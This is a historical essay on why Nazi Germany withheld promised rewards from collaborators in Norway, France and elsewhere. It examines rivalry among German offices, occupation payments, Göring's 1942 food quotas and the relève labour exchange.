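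Historians disagree about Germany's plans for the Slavs. Deák grants that enslavement and murder might have been the final outcome, but points out that Slovaks, Croats and Bulgarians served as Hitler's trusted allies in the meantime. Germany let Bulgaria stay out of the war against the Soviet Union. Czech workers received the same rations as Germans, and Germany did not deport non-Jewish Czechs to the East en masse. Deák also sees no proof that the Germans respected Italians, Hungarians or Romanians more than Slavs. Germany made concessions to Italy and Romania while those countries seemed reliable, and shot or enslaved their soldiers once they changed sides. Deák concludes that the Germans felt unmitigated hatred only for Poles and Jews.

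Deák is right that being Slavic did not decide a people's treatment. German settlement plans explain most of the cases that race does not. Slovakia, Croatia and Bulgaria lay outside the area that the General Plan East marked out for German settlement, so their governments could exist without obstructing it. Ukraine, Lithuania, Poland, Estonia and Latvia lay inside it, and none of them got a state, even though Nazi racial experts rated Estonians and Latvians more highly than the others. Deák's evidence about the Czechs is weaker. Armaments workers received decent rations in 1943, but that is compatible with Hitler's earlier order to Germanize the Czech lands over a period of years behind a façade of autonomy.

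Other reviewers question the book's larger framework. Ziemann finds the link between occupation policy and the resettlement of ethnic Germans poorly explained, and traces the idea to the German historian Götz Aly. Moses (2010), in *Mark Mazower. Hitler's Empire*, welcomes the book's connection of Nazi rule with European colonialism, but notes that most Holocaust historians reject this connection and put antisemitism at the centre. Neither objection concerns Germany's refusal to use nationalism.

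Many Germans did not share the refusal, which is a harder problem for Mazower's thesis. Deák credits some army officers and minor officials with real success in winning over local people against Stalin. These men worked for the same government as Koch, who wanted to keep Ukrainians out of high school.

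## Rivalry between the SS, the Foreign Office and the occupation administrations

The army officers who let Vlasov talk about a free Russia may have meant what they said, but they had no power over Koch, Himmler or Hitler.

Nazi Germany was a polycracy, a state whose agencies competed and had overlapping powers. One office could sincerely promise a collaborator something that another then took from him, without anyone in Berlin deciding to cheat him.

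### The historians of polycracy

*Polycracy as an A-system of Rule?* (Court and Kistner, 2019) traces the word "polycracy" to Johannes Popitz, a Finance Ministry official of the 1920s who complained that private interests and half-independent bodies were taking over the work of the German state. The jurist Carl Schmitt developed the idea in 1931. Both men were describing a weak democracy, and historians only later applied the word to the Nazi dictatorship that replaced it.

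In *Behemoth* (1942), Franz Neumann, a lawyer who had fled Germany, similarly portrayed the Nazi Party, the army, the civil service and big industry as four blocs that governed by bargaining with one another, and he doubted whether this counted as a state at all. Martin Broszat's *Der Staat Hitlers* (1969) explained how regular government had decayed. The cabinet met for the last time in February 1938. Hitler gave special commissions to men he trusted, and they competed to carry out aims he had stated only vaguely. Peter Hüttenberger made "polycracy" a standard term in a 1976 essay. He emphasized that the blocs kept growing, shrinking and splitting, so an office that was useful to a collaborator in 1940 could be useless by 1943.

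In 1981 the British historian Tim Mason named the two sides of the argument over how Nazi policy was made. Intentionalists, among them Klaus Hildebrand and Eberhard Jäckel, who also wrote on Hitler and France, hold that Hitler's aims drove German policy and that rivalry mainly affected the details. Functionalists such as Martin Broszat and Hans Mommsen hold that the structure of the regime produced policies nobody had fully planned. Mommsen called Hitler a weak dictator in some respects.

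The Swiss historian Walther Hofer, whom Court and Kistner quote, objected that the rivalries "were directed not against Hitler but for him". Officials competed to guess what Hitler wanted and deliver it first. If Hofer is right, no official could withhold for long anything Hitler clearly wanted a collaborator to have.

### How a promise gets lost

Rivalry can empty a promise in four steps:

1. An official who needs a collaborator's help promises him something that belongs to another office.
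2. A rival office backs a different client, either because it would have to pay for the promise or because it wants the first office to fail.
3. A third agency takes the thing itself, such as ships, prisoners or control of the police.
4. Everyone appeals to Hitler, who postpones his ruling. Until he decides, whoever holds the thing keeps it.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that Quisling's help is worth 4 to the German navy and that the reward he wants would leave the German civil administration 10 worse off. Germany as a whole would lose 6, so a single ruler would refuse the exchange. But the navy gains 4 and loses nothing, so it makes the promise.

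Now suppose that the civil administration would lose only 3 from the reward. Germany as a whole would gain 1 from the deal, but the civil administration would still obstruct it if it could. Rivalry causes the breach only in this case. When the loss was 10, a united government would also have withheld the reward, although it would not have promised it to Quisling in the first place.

Obstruction also becomes more likely as more offices have to agree. If four offices must cooperate, and each independently has a 70% chance of doing so, the promise has a 24% chance of being kept.

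Competing German offices could each attract collaborators with worthless promises, and none had to face all the consequences of disappointing them later. This fits fairly well with an argument by the economist James Buchanan, which opens *Macht und Moral* (Seibel 2010), a study of the persecution of Jews in occupied France. Buchanan argued that a monopolist supplies less than competitors would, so a monopoly is preferable if somebody must sell harmful things.

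### Quisling's German friends and enemies

Josef Terboven arrived in Oslo in April 1940 knowing little about Quisling. He later complained that he had practically been pulled off the street for the job of Reichskommissar. At an early meeting, Quisling could not give accurate membership figures for his party or name its district leaders. Terboven decided that the party might become useful to Germany, but only under a different leader. The account of what followed comes largely from Mispelkamp, who used the German navy's records, which cover the navy's grievances in detail but contain little about Terboven's reasons.

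Two of Quisling's German supporters had helped bring him to Hitler's attention before the invasion: Rosenberg, who then ran the Nazi Party's foreign policy office, and Grand Admiral Erich Raeder, the head of the navy. Rosenberg shared much of his ideology. The navy wanted safe ports, working shipyards and a quiet population, and Hermann Boehm, its commander in Norway, thought a friendly Norwegian government would help it get them. Boehm and Raeder wanted an honourable peace and a federation in which Norway kept its territory. They knew most Norwegians did not want Quisling, but they had no other Norwegian politician who would work for such a union.

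Terboven got rid of Rosenberg's men first. He told one of them, Hans-Wilhelm Scheidt, that Quisling did not need two sets of German advisers. Another, Arno Schickedanz, was the liaison between Oslo and the Reich Chancellery, a post needed only while the two had no direct teleprinter link. Terboven had a teleprinter installed in his office and got the Foreign Office to lay a line to Berlin, which made the post unnecessary by the end of May.

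In June Terboven negotiated with the leaders of the Norwegian parliament. He demanded that they depose the king and the exiled government and accept a new State Council, and he threatened to put Quisling in power if they refused. He also told them that Hitler would recall him once they agreed. They gave in on 18 June. Terboven had offered them the government that Rosenberg and the navy wanted for Quisling.

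He then tried to replace Quisling as party leader with Jonas Lie, a police officer he knew. On 30 June, by Boehm's account, he boasted to the German commanders in Oslo that he had worked on Quisling "with schnapps and a mallet". Within days he sent Quisling to Germany, supposedly for a study visit.

The scheme failed because Terboven had annoyed too many people. Boehm reported it to Raeder, who took it to Hitler. Quisling's associate Albert Viljam Hagelin kept Lie away from the party's funds. A Norwegian margarine manufacturer who knew Raeder wrote to him, and a naval courier plane carried the letter to Germany. Ribbentrop, who was quarrelling with Terboven over how soon neutral diplomats had to leave Norway, made sure that a letter from Quisling reached Hitler.

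Hitler received Quisling on 16 August and told him that he could imagine a young Norway only under Quisling's party, Nasjonal Samling. Before the end of the month, he ordered that Quisling be put in charge of the Norwegian administration. On 25 September Terboven banned every other party and appointed commissioners to run the ministries. *Navigating troubled waters* (Hetland, Karcher and Simonsen, 2020) reports that nine of the thirteen commissioners belonged to Nasjonal Samling, and that Terboven gave the party a role only because Hitler demanded it.

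Quisling gained from German rivalry in 1940. Without it, Terboven would probably have removed him. The parliamentarians lost, because they had given way in June but got neither the council they had negotiated nor Terboven's departure.

### A government that kept receding

Terboven could not refuse Hitler's order, so he delayed carrying it out. The commissioners answered to him, and he told Quisling that a proper government would replace them the following March, then later set two more dates.

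| Date set | Who gave it | What was supposed to happen | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1941 | Terboven | A Quisling government replaces the commissioners | The commissioners stayed |
| 25 September 1941 | Hans Lammers, head of the Reich Chancellery | A new government takes office at the latest | The commissioners stayed |
| 1 May 1942 | Terboven | Peace talks end and many German officials go home | Germany signed no treaty |

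Meanwhile, other agencies took over much of what a Norwegian government would have run. Quisling had asked for the justice and police departments in May 1940, and Jonas Lie, by then nominally his supporter, became commissioner for the police. But Hetland and colleagues describe a letter of 25 October 1940 in which Wilhelm Rediess, the senior SS officer in Norway, told Lie to submit all future police edicts and decisions to him for approval. This gave the SS control of the police even though Quisling's party held the ministry.

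Terboven thought schools unimportant and let Nasjonal Samling do more or less as it liked with them, until a teachers' revolt in early 1942 threatened public order and the German police arrested about 1,100 teachers. Hetland and colleagues find that across the administration, the more a field mattered to Germany, the less of it Norwegians controlled. Terboven also encouraged what he called a "free play of forces" among the competing offices and rewarded the winners, much as Hitler did in Berlin.

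Relations between Terboven and the navy got worse in March 1941. Terboven had sent a fish-processing ship, the *Hamburg*, to the Lofoten Islands without consulting Boehm. British commandos landed there on 4 March and destroyed it. Terboven told Hitler that he had been warning the navy for months that the ship was in danger, and Boehm replied that the navy had been warning Terboven. From then on the two men treated each other as enemies.

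The clearest case of one office blocking another's promise concerned Norwegian merchant ships abroad. To lure them home, the naval command in Berlin offered to let owners keep any ship that returned voluntarily and to release further ships from the same company as a reward. Terboven alone was responsible for applying the scheme in Norway. Boehm complained in January 1942 that Terboven had neither told the shipowners about the offer nor let the press mention it.

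Later that month Terboven at last asked Quisling to form a government. Boehm warned Quisling to get written guarantees from both Terboven and Hitler before accepting. Terboven persuaded Quisling to accept that the Reichskommissar would stay by arguing that otherwise the army commander, Nikolaus von Falkenhorst, could declare a state of siege in a crisis and take power for himself. This argument impressed Quisling more than Boehm's warning did.

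Quisling took office on 1 February. Ten days later, a notice drafted by Falkenhorst stated that the Reichskommissar still held executive power. Boehm reported to Raeder that Quisling had acquired an empty title.

### Bormann's order of 12 August 1942

The Nazi Party tried to reduce the number of offices competing for collaborators. On 12 August 1942 Martin Bormann, as head of the Party Chancellery, ordered that within the Party, its formations and its affiliated associations, only Himmler could negotiate with "Germanic" nationalist groups in Denmark, Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands. Rosenberg's foreign policy office, the Hitler Youth and the German Labour Front (the Nazi organization that had replaced trade unions) could no longer make their own arrangements with Mussert, Quisling or the Flemish nationalists.

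The order did not bind the army, and the two Reichskommissars remained in charge as state officials. The military administration in Brussels could keep working through the VNV while the SS built up DeVlag against it. In the Netherlands, Fritz Schmidt, one of Seyss-Inquart's senior commissioners, continued to support Mussert against the SS. Schmidt was close to Bormann, yet he was resisting the monopoly that Bormann had just announced. Mussert lost his most useful German supporter when Schmidt died in June 1943 after falling from a train in France.

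Collaborators did no better after Bormann gave the SS sole authority to negotiate with them for the Party, which suggests that rivalry between German agencies was not the main obstacle. This evidence is limited, because the SS was the agency least interested in separate Dutch, Flemish or Norwegian states. Himmler wanted SS recruits and the eventual absorption of these territories into the Reich, so he could make German policy more consistent without offering Mussert anything Mussert wanted.

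In Norway, Quisling also had fewer useful allies that autumn. After reading a letter in which Lammers confirmed that Hitler had postponed the peace treaty, Raeder wrote to Boehm on 23 October that he could do nothing more. He said that Hitler wanted the new situation and that the navy would have to adapt to it "through the greatest restraint". He thought he might at most ask Hitler to let Quisling keep approaching him directly about important matters.

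Terboven won his quarrel with the navy largely by luck. On 31 December 1942 British ships drove off a German attack on an Arctic convoy, and Hitler raged at Raeder about the uselessness of big warships. Raeder resigned, and his successor, Karl Dönitz, replaced many senior officers. Boehm had lost his command in Norway by March 1943. Raeder later told the Nuremberg tribunal that the failure of his Norwegian policy had contributed to his retirement. Mispelkamp reasonably doubts this, since Raeder had given up the fight over that policy in October 1942.

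### What each German authority wanted from France

The German authorities that dealt with France, in what Seibel calls a power-sharing regime, wanted different things from it in 1941.

| German authority | What it wanted |
|---|---|
| Armed forces high command | Airfields in Syria, a supply route through Tunisia, a naval base at Dakar |
| Military commander in Paris | Order, a working economy and regular payment of occupation costs |
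| Foreign Office, through Ambassador Otto Abetz | A French government committed against Britain and dealing with Germany through the embassy |
| SS and security police | Control of policing and faster persecution of Jews |

The SS was still fairly weak in Paris and worked with French extremists to show what it could do. On the night of 2 to 3 October 1941, followers of the French fascist Eugène Deloncle bombed synagogues in the city with explosives supplied by the German security police. The military commander, Otto von Stülpnagel, had not known of the plan and demanded the recall of the police officers responsible. He was trying to run a quiet occupation with the help of the French authorities, while another German service was arming people who despised those authorities. Stülpnagel resigned the following February after a dispute over the shooting of hostages, and that spring Hitler gave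 an SS general, Carl Oberg, authority over the German police in France.

Oberg then found that he needed French policemen too. In August 1942 he agreed with René Bousquet, the French police chief, to give the French police more independence in return for their cooperation. The French police rounded up foreign Jews in the unoccupied zone, where Germany had no troops or police of its own, and handed them over for deportation to Auschwitz.

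On 23 August, priests in the diocese of Toulouse read out a letter from their archbishop, Jules-Géraud Saliège, condemning the deportations. Other bishops also protested publicly. Seibel argues that these protests changed the calculations of the Vichy government, which depended on Catholic support. From September it refused to carry out the deportation programme as agreed, and the SS could not overcome its passive resistance. Germany still deported 75,000 Jews from France, nearly all of whom were murdered, but about three quarters of the 320,000 Jews registered in 1940 survived. Vichy had first used its police to help the SS, but power-sharing gave it leverage because the SS lacked the men to replace it.

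### The Paris Protocols

The most ambitious Franco-German agreement of the occupation began with a revolt in Iraq. In April 1941 Iraqi officers hostile to Britain seized power in Baghdad, and by early May they were fighting British troops. Germany wanted to send them aircraft and weapons, and the shortest route ran through Syria, which Vichy controlled.

Abetz used this military need to open a political negotiation with Admiral François Darlan, who had become the effective head of Pétain's government in February. Darlan agreed in early May to let German aircraft land in Syria and to send French weapons stored there to Iraq. He met Hitler on 11 May. Further talks in Paris, with General Walter Warlimont representing the German high command, led to three military protocols covering Syria, Tunisia and West Africa, which Darlan signed at the end of the month.

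German aircraft were using Syrian airfields before the talks in Paris had finished, so the high command already had what it needed most urgently. France got the modest relief over prisoners and occupation costs described earlier. Its larger reward was in a supplementary protocol that Abetz and Darlan added to the military ones. Germany promised political and economic concessions that would let the French government justify to its people the risk of war with Britain and the United States.

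Abetz could sign a promise of concessions, but he could grant very few himself. The high command held the prisoners of war, the Gauleiter controlled Alsace and Moselle, and only Hitler could restore French sovereignty in the occupied zone. The protocol did not list the concessions, so neither Hitler, the high command nor the Gauleiter had agreed to give anything up.

The agreement collapsed within weeks. General Maxime Weygand, who represented Vichy in North Africa, returned in early June and argued fiercely against giving Germany bases there. The French cabinet then insisted that Germany make political concessions before getting the African bases. British and Free French troops invaded Syria on 8 June, after the Iraqi revolt had failed. Two weeks later Germany attacked the Soviet Union. In July Vichy asked for a new relationship to replace the armistice, but Hitler expected a quick victory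 in the East and saw no need to make concessions for French help. Some military deliveries through Tunisia went ahead, but Germany never got its base at Dakar.

After the war, Weygand's admirers credited him with stopping the protocols. Paxton's *Vichy France* gives much more weight to the Germans' role, because Darlan kept seeking a broad settlement after Weygand's protest and Berlin showed little interest. Paxton's account fits the order of events better. Weygand led the French to demand more, but the supplementary protocol had already promised them political concessions, which Hitler was unwilling to make.

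Rivalry explains how Darlan got a written promise of concessions, but it does much less to explain why Germany did not keep it. Abetz and the high command worked together in May, neither the SS nor the military commander in Paris wrecked the agreement, and Hitler could have authorized the concessions but did not.

### Did Abetz believe in it?

Abetz, an art teacher from Baden, had tried to bring young French and German people together long before he joined the Nazis. He helped organize a meeting in the Black Forest in 1930 and kept arranging such meetings until Hitler came to power. He then did similar work for the Hitler Youth and Ribbentrop, courting French journalists and war veterans, until the French government barred him from the country in 1939. He returned with the German army the next year.

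Contemporaries disagreed about whose interests Otto Abetz, the German ambassador, served. Goebbels thought him soft and "completely entangled in the French mentality". At Abetz's trial in 1949, a former aide to Pétain testified that people in Vichy had congratulated themselves daily on having him as ambassador. The prosecutor said that nobody had served Hitler's designs better. The court sentenced Abetz to twenty years, chiefly for his part in anti-Jewish measures, art theft and the deportation of workers, but he was free by 1954.

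*Annäherung an Frankreich im Dienste Hitlers?* (Ray 2000) concludes that Abetz wanted a lasting understanding with France, while Hitler despised the country and never seriously considered a partnership. But the understanding Abetz wanted always included more power for Germany. He had supported revising the Versailles treaty from the start, and by the late 1930s he expected France to give up much of its influence in Europe in return for German goodwill. In Ray's account, reconciliation became an obsession, and Abetz was willing to sacrifice the freedom of Czechs and Poles for it, and then the safety of Jews in France.

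Abetz said after the war that he had sometimes played the hardliner so that Berlin would trust him and he could prevent something worse. That is hard to accept as a general defence, because he asked Berlin for immediate anti-Jewish measures in France and his embassy looted Jewish-owned art. He also had good reason to make such a claim in court. But party rivals had attacked him as a friend of Jews and half a Frenchman, so he did not invent their suspicion.

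Abetz was probably sincere about wanting an agreement with France and also useful to Hitler in deceiving it. Darlan and Laval could see that Abetz wanted collaboration to succeed, but they could infer almost nothing from his enthusiasm about Hitler's willingness to make concessions.

### Cause or manner?

Hitler ruled in Quisling's favour in August 1940, but Terboven found ways to delay carrying out the order, and Quisling was not appointed until seventeen months later, in February 1942. This delay is the strongest evidence that rivalry caused harm by itself. The offer to the shipowners is a similar case, because the navy was ready to honour it but Terboven did not announce it.

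But Hitler settled the quarrel over the ships quickly. Raeder raised the question of seizing returning Norwegian ships with Terboven on 15 January 1942, Terboven answered on the 17th, and Hitler ruled for Raeder on the 22nd. The two offices had a written agreement two days later. Hitler could have ended the argument over Norway's status just as quickly, but he chose to leave it unresolved for years.

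Hitler also told different people what they hoped to hear. In September 1940, according to Raeder's minutes, he agreed that Norway should have some sovereignty, with its own diplomats and an army on the German model. In February 1942, after Quisling had described much the same future to him, Hitler told Goebbels that Quisling's ideas were naive. Goebbels noted that Hitler had answered Quisling evasively. There is little sign that Hitler had ever committed himself to what Raeder wrote down, though it is possible, as a functionalist could argue, that he had changed his mind under Terboven's influence.

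The navy lost the quarrel between Boehm and Terboven in early 1943, but Hitler still signed no treaty with Norway. This suggests that the quarrel had not been holding up a settlement. Hitler received Boehm on 29 September 1943, three days after Terboven had read out the promise of Norwegian independence, and listened for over an hour to his complaints about Terboven. A month later Hitler's naval adjutant wrote to Boehm that Hitler thought Boehm had been right. Terboven nevertheless stayed in office, even after he angered Hitler that November by arresting more than 1,200 Oslo students without consulting Berlin.

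The two sides differed more over Norway's future than Mispelkamp suggests in calling their dispute one of form, not substance. Mispelkamp's reason is that both wanted a fascist government there, but Terboven once told Boehm that Germany could merge with Norway more easily than Bavaria had merged with Prussia, while Boehm wanted a peace treaty by April 1941 and a Norwegian state with its own territory and army. Mispelkamp's judgment is more convincing about the outcome, since Hitler was not willing to grant what Boehm wanted, whoever won the argument in Oslo.

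Rivalry strongly affected what collaborators believed. Quisling complained to Berlin that Terboven was the obstacle and asked Hitler to overrule him. Quisling had some reason to think this would work, because Hitler had rescued him in 1940, and Raeder, Boehm and Rosenberg kept encouraging him afterwards. A united German administration would also have refused him in the end, but he would probably have understood this sooner.

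## The demands of wartime exploitation

The German offices that fought over Norway and France all wanted more from the occupied countries. Germany needed foreign money, food and labour immediately. Many of the rewards that collaborators asked for would have reduced the supply, since a released prisoner stopped working on a German farm and a lower occupation charge left Germany less money for trucks. German troops and police could also take much of what a local government refused to give. If this is right, Germany withheld rewards because they would have left it with less and it could get the goods without them.

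This explanation works even if Germany had no secret plan and no contempt for its partners. Its weak point is that Germany could apparently have granted some rewards, such as a title, a public statement or a peace treaty, without giving up any grain.

### What France paid

The armistice obliged France to pay for the upkeep of German troops on its soil but did not name a sum. German negotiators set it at 20 million Reichsmarks a day. Germany had already imposed an exchange rate of 20 francs to the mark, so the bill came to 400 million francs a day. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) reports that this rate overvalued the mark by about 50 percent. At a fairer rate of about 13.3 francs, the bill would have been about 267 million francs a day.

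The Banque de France, the central bank, credited the francs to a German account, and German buyers used them to pay French firms and farmers. French negotiators reported that Hans Hemmen, the head of the German economic delegation, told them Germany could "buy the whole of France" with the money. The sellers were properly paid, but the French government had to provide the money. The government covered about 30 percent of its wartime spending from taxes and 36 percent by borrowing, and the central bank created the money for the rest.

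In May 1941 Germany cut the daily charge to 15 million marks, or 300 million francs. This was one of the few rewards France got for the Paris Protocols, and it cost Germany little because German buyers had been unable to spend the full amount. On 15 December 1942, a month after occupying the south, Germany raised the charge to 25 million marks, or 500 million francs. The cut had saved France 100 million francs a day for about nineteen months, but the new rate was 100 million a day higher than the original, so by the summer of 1944 France had lost the whole saving.

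| Year | Share of French output paid to Germany | Payments (billion francs, rounded) | French output (billion francs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 19.5% | 82 | 419 |
| 1941 | 36.8% | 144 | 392 |
| 1942 | 36.9% | 157 | 424 |
| 1943 | 55.5% | 274 | 493 |
| 1944 | 27.9% | 206 | 739 |

The figures for 1940 and 1944 cover only part of a year of occupation. The totals also include more than the daily charge, which alone would have come to about 183 billion francs in 1943. Much of the rest was trade credit. When a French firm exported goods to Germany, the French side paid the firm in francs and received a claim on Berlin. These claims reached almost 119 billion francs by the end of 1943. In December of that year, Pierre Cathala, the French finance minister, was still arguing that Germany would one day repay them.

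At 1939 prices, the payments add up to 111 percent of French output in the last year before the war. Hemmen had justified them by pointing to the reparations imposed on Germany after the First World War. By the best estimate, those reparations came to about 83 percent of a year's German output, and Germany defaulted on them. The yearly shares in the table add up to 177 percent because the French economy was shrinking. On these figures, output during the occupation averaged little more than three fifths of its 1939 level. Germany's true share was somewhat lower, because official statistics leave out the black market, which may have reached 15 to 20 percent of output according to White, in *The Long Shadow of Vichy*.

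Scherner and White, in *Paying for Hitler's War*, cite research by Marcel Boldorf and Jonas Scherner showing that Germany spent a considerable part of this money on the Eastern Front rather than on the occupation. France had agreed to pay for an occupying army, not for the invasion of the Soviet Union, so the charge was arguably another breach of the armistice.

A peace treaty would have ended the armistice, which was the basis for both the daily charge and the detention of the prisoners. Delaying the treaty was therefore worth at least 300 million francs a day to Germany, whatever Hitler intended for Morocco or Alsace. German forces drew on a similar account at Norway's central bank, and the treaty Quisling kept requesting would have put that access in question too. But Germany could have written large payments into a treaty, as the victors had done in 1871 and 1919. The money is therefore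 a better explanation for why Hitler was in no hurry than for why he never offered terms.

French officials kept paying partly because they hoped for a settlement, and Germany benefited from that hope without granting one. Yves Bréart de Boisanger, the governor of the Banque de France, said that if he had viewed the charges purely as a financial matter, he would soon have asked the government to suspend them. He did not ask, because he believed that France and Germany had to be reconciled and that France's interests depended on how Europe's economy was organized.

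### Göring's conference of 6 August 1942

In the summer of 1942 Hermann Göring, who directed much of the war economy through the Four-Year Plan office, summoned the men who ran the occupied territories to the Air Ministry in Berlin. Yad Vashem's *Protocol of a meeting held by Goering with the Reichskommissaren* lists Seyss-Inquart, Terboven, Lohse, Koch and Rosenberg among those present, along with Fritz Sauckel, Hitler's commissioner for labour. The German stenographic record is document 170-USSR in the International Military Tribunal's *Trial of the Major War Criminals* (1949).

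German armies were advancing on the Caucasus, but Göring complained that the public got no benefit from these victories. The Gauleiter had told him the day before that Germans did not have enough to eat. He told the governors that their job was to get the utmost out of the peoples in their charge, and that he did not care if they reported people collapsing from hunger. These peoples were all enemies, he said, and "by your humane measures you will win over none of them". Harvard Law School Library's *Transcript for IMT* reproduces this English version of his words, which a Soviet prosecutor read out at Nuremberg. If Göring was right, Germany had no reason to reward these peoples, because rewards would not win their goodwill.

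Göring was equally plain about collaboration. He said that only Abetz practised it, and "I don't do collaboration". He would say he was collaborating with the French only if they voluntarily handed over goods until they had no more to give. He mentioned no payment in return. He saw Laval's job as keeping Abetz calm, and was willing to let Laval into Maxim's, a Paris restaurant he wanted to reserve for Germans.

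Göring then announced what France would deliver in the coming year.

| Product | Delivered the year before (tons) | New demand (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Bread grain | 550,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Fodder grain | 550,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Meat | 135,000 | 350,000 |
| Fats | 23,000 | 60,000 |
| Potatoes | 125,000 | 300,000 |
| Vegetables | 15,000 | 150,000 |

The English version read in court gives 600,000 tons of fats, ten times the German figure. The bread grain alone came to about 80 grams, or roughly 280 calories, a day for each of some 40 million French people. White reports that the official French ration for an adult fell from 2,500 calories a day in 1939 to 1,200 at its lowest. Göring gave his officials two weeks to propose how to collect the food and said there would be no more debate about the amount.

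Being classed as Germanic did not help the Dutch. Göring did not care at all whether they were Germanic. He called them a nation of traitors to the German cause, though he added that in their place he might have behaved the same way. He thought it would be useful if hunger left them too weak to rebel, as long as those producing armaments and food got just enough to keep going.

Some of Göring's remarks were bluster. He said he hoped inflation would make the franc worthless, which would also have ruined the German account at the Banque de France. He was shouting at subordinates he considered soft, and the record does not show that Hitler had approved every remark. But the quotas were instructions, and the governors treated them that way and haggled over them. When Göring demanded 500,000 tons of fish from Norway, Terboven replied that he would need his fishing boats back from the navy.

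### One prisoner for three workers

Six weeks before Göring's speech, Laval had announced a bargain that did include a reward. Sauckel wanted another 150,000 skilled French workers for German factories, and in May Hitler had ordered conscription to begin. To avoid conscription, Laval proposed the *relève* (relief), under which Germany would release one prisoner of war for every three skilled workers who went there. Occhino and colleagues recount that Hitler agreed on 6 June to release 50,000 prisoners on these terms. Laval announced the scheme on 22 June, in the same broadcast in which he wished for a German victory.

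The terms of Laval's exchange favoured Germany, where the French prisoners were already working. Germany would receive three skilled workers for each prisoner it released, so the full scheme would have given it a net gain of 100,000 workers. Germany still held 931,000 French prisoners that November. At the same rate, France would have had to send almost 2.8 million skilled workers to get them all back.

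Germany kept to the terms. Historians usually estimate that about 90,000 prisoners came home under the scheme, including those released after the workers were no longer volunteers. But too few people volunteered to satisfy Sauckel. The number of French civilians working in Germany rose from about 49,000 in September 1941 to 135,000 in November 1942, and part of that increase came before the scheme began.

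On 4 September 1942, less than eleven weeks after Laval's broadcast, a French decree made men aged 18 to 50 and many unmarried women liable for compulsory labour. In February 1943 Vichy created the Service du travail obligatoire, which required two years' work from men born in 1920, 1921 and 1922. Germany had promised to release prisoners in exchange for workers and did so, and there is no sign that it had promised not to demand more. It therefore broke none of the deal's terms, but Laval still failed to avoid conscription, which was what he had most wanted from the deal. Because the conscription laws were French, his own government had to enforce them.

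Germany had 649,000 French civilian workers by the autumn of 1943. Some were probably former prisoners, because Germany had begun to reclassify prisoners as civilian workers without sending them home. Even so, Sauckel got far more people by force than by exchange.

### Did Germany lose output by refusing concessions?

People who work willingly usually work harder, hide less and need fewer guards than people who are forced to work. If Germany had put its war economy first, one might therefore have expected it to make concessions to win goodwill.

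Liberman (1996) gives the main reply to this objection in *Does Conquest Pay?*. Liberman compared occupations by Germany, Japan, the Soviet Union and the western Allies, and concluded that a ruthless invader can exploit an industrial society by repressing opposition and compelling the defeated to collaborate. People in industrial countries depend on wages, rations, coal and railways, which gives an occupier many ways to pressure them. According to Alex Danchev's critical review, *Vassals can be good for you* (Times Higher Education, 1996), Liberman puts the value of an unwilling subject country at about half that of a committed ally.

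Half of an ally's contribution was a lot for Germany to get without offering anything, but Germany still lacked the other half. Suppose that France would have supplied 100 as a committed ally and supplied 50 under compulsion. Germany would then have gained from any concession that made France an ally and took less than 50 from Germany. Material concessions could easily have taken that much. Releasing the prisoners would have removed almost a million men from German farms and factories, and an allied France would have wanted some of its own output for its army. A political concession would have taken less, but it probably would not have made France a committed ally, because Pétain did not want to fight Britain and most of the public was hostile to Germany.

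Denmark, the country to which Germany had conceded most, provides a rough test of whether political concessions increased deliveries. According to Scherner and White's summary of the figures in *Occupied economies* (Klemann, Kudryashov and colleagues, 2012), France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany, while Denmark delivered only about a tenth. The comparison is imperfect because Germany mainly wanted Denmark's food exports, but it supports the claim that concessions reduced deliveries, since a government with real powers can use them to refuse German demands.

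Occhino and colleagues note Liberman's argument that shortages of raw materials, rather than active or passive resistance, caused the decline in output in western Europe. Coercion may therefore not explain the fall in French output, since the British blockade would have continued whatever Hitler promised Pétain.

Germany failed to obtain some goods by force. Klemann and Kudryashov estimate that clandestine production made up 20 to 25 percent of Dutch farm output. A popular Dutch government might have collected more of this food, though farmers under rationing sell on the black market even when they approve of their government.

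Germany had already conceded France a government, which increased what Germany could extract. French officials collected the taxes, sold the bonds and enforced the price controls, and Germany needed few troops to keep order. The Wilson Quarterly (2008) quotes Occhino and colleagues' judgment that the payments were probably the "maximum degree of exploitation that is feasible when a state is left intact". On this evidence, Germany probably lost little French industrial output by refusing to grant a peace treaty or restore full sovereignty.

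Germany lost output through smaller mistakes. In May 1942 Hitler insisted that French workers in Germany earn less than Germans, while Sauckel was trying to recruit them. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, saw that French factories could not produce more for Germany while Sauckel was taking their workers, so in the autumn of 1943 he had selected factories exempted from the labour draft. The number of French civilians working in Germany then hardly changed, reaching only 655,000 by August 1944. The exemption gave workers a strong reason to stay in their jobs, and it did not require Germany to give up territory or sign a treaty.

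Refusing concessions probably did more damage in the East, because the Germans could not supervise villagers in forests as closely as workers in factories. Göring opened his conference by insisting that humane measures won nobody over. Lohse told the conference that the crops in Belarus were good but that, in more than half of the area, people could hardly harvest them because of partisan attacks. He had about twenty officials for a region the size of a Prussian province. Göring answered that two energetic Russian mayors near Bryansk had raised home guards and fought the partisans better than anyone else. He was probably thinking of Lokot, a district that the German army let Russians administer themselves in return for food and help against the partisans.

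The arrangement near Bryansk would not necessarily have worked elsewhere. Lohse said that the Germans had guaranteed property to Belarusians, but that they still would not side with the Germans without constant protection, because the partisans would kill them and burn their farms.

Danchev objects that Liberman measures profit too narrowly, because conquest also provoked the coalition that defeated Germany. Measuring only economic output also misses much of what willing partners could provide, such as soldiers who did not desert and police who knew their district. Hitler's preference for Russian workers over a Russian army makes some sense, since guards could force miners to dig coal without needing the loyalty that an army required. But this preference meant giving up help that Germany could not get by force.

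### Why demands grew as the war turned

In 1943, when Germany needed partners more than ever, it took more than half of France's recorded output. White connects the increase in German demands with the defeat at Stalingrad, but they had begun to rise earlier. Germany had counted on a short campaign against the Soviet Union. When the attack stalled in the winter of 1941 to 1942, Germany had to mobilize its economy fully, and Sauckel's labor recruitment drive and Göring's food quotas followed within months.

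Mobilization created labor shortages that only foreigners could fill. Sauckel told Göring's conference that the army had taken over a million men from German agriculture in recent years, and that he had already had to send more than 600,000 workers to replace them. The people doing the extra work also needed food. Returning prisoners or reducing food deliveries would therefore have hurt Germany more in 1943 than in 1940, when it expected the war to end soon.

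France lost most of its leverage in November 1942, when it lost its fleet and North Africa. Less than five weeks after crossing the demarcation line, Germany raised the daily occupation charge by two thirds. Vichy could still stop its officials from working with the Germans, but its ministers feared the Germans would then govern more harshly.

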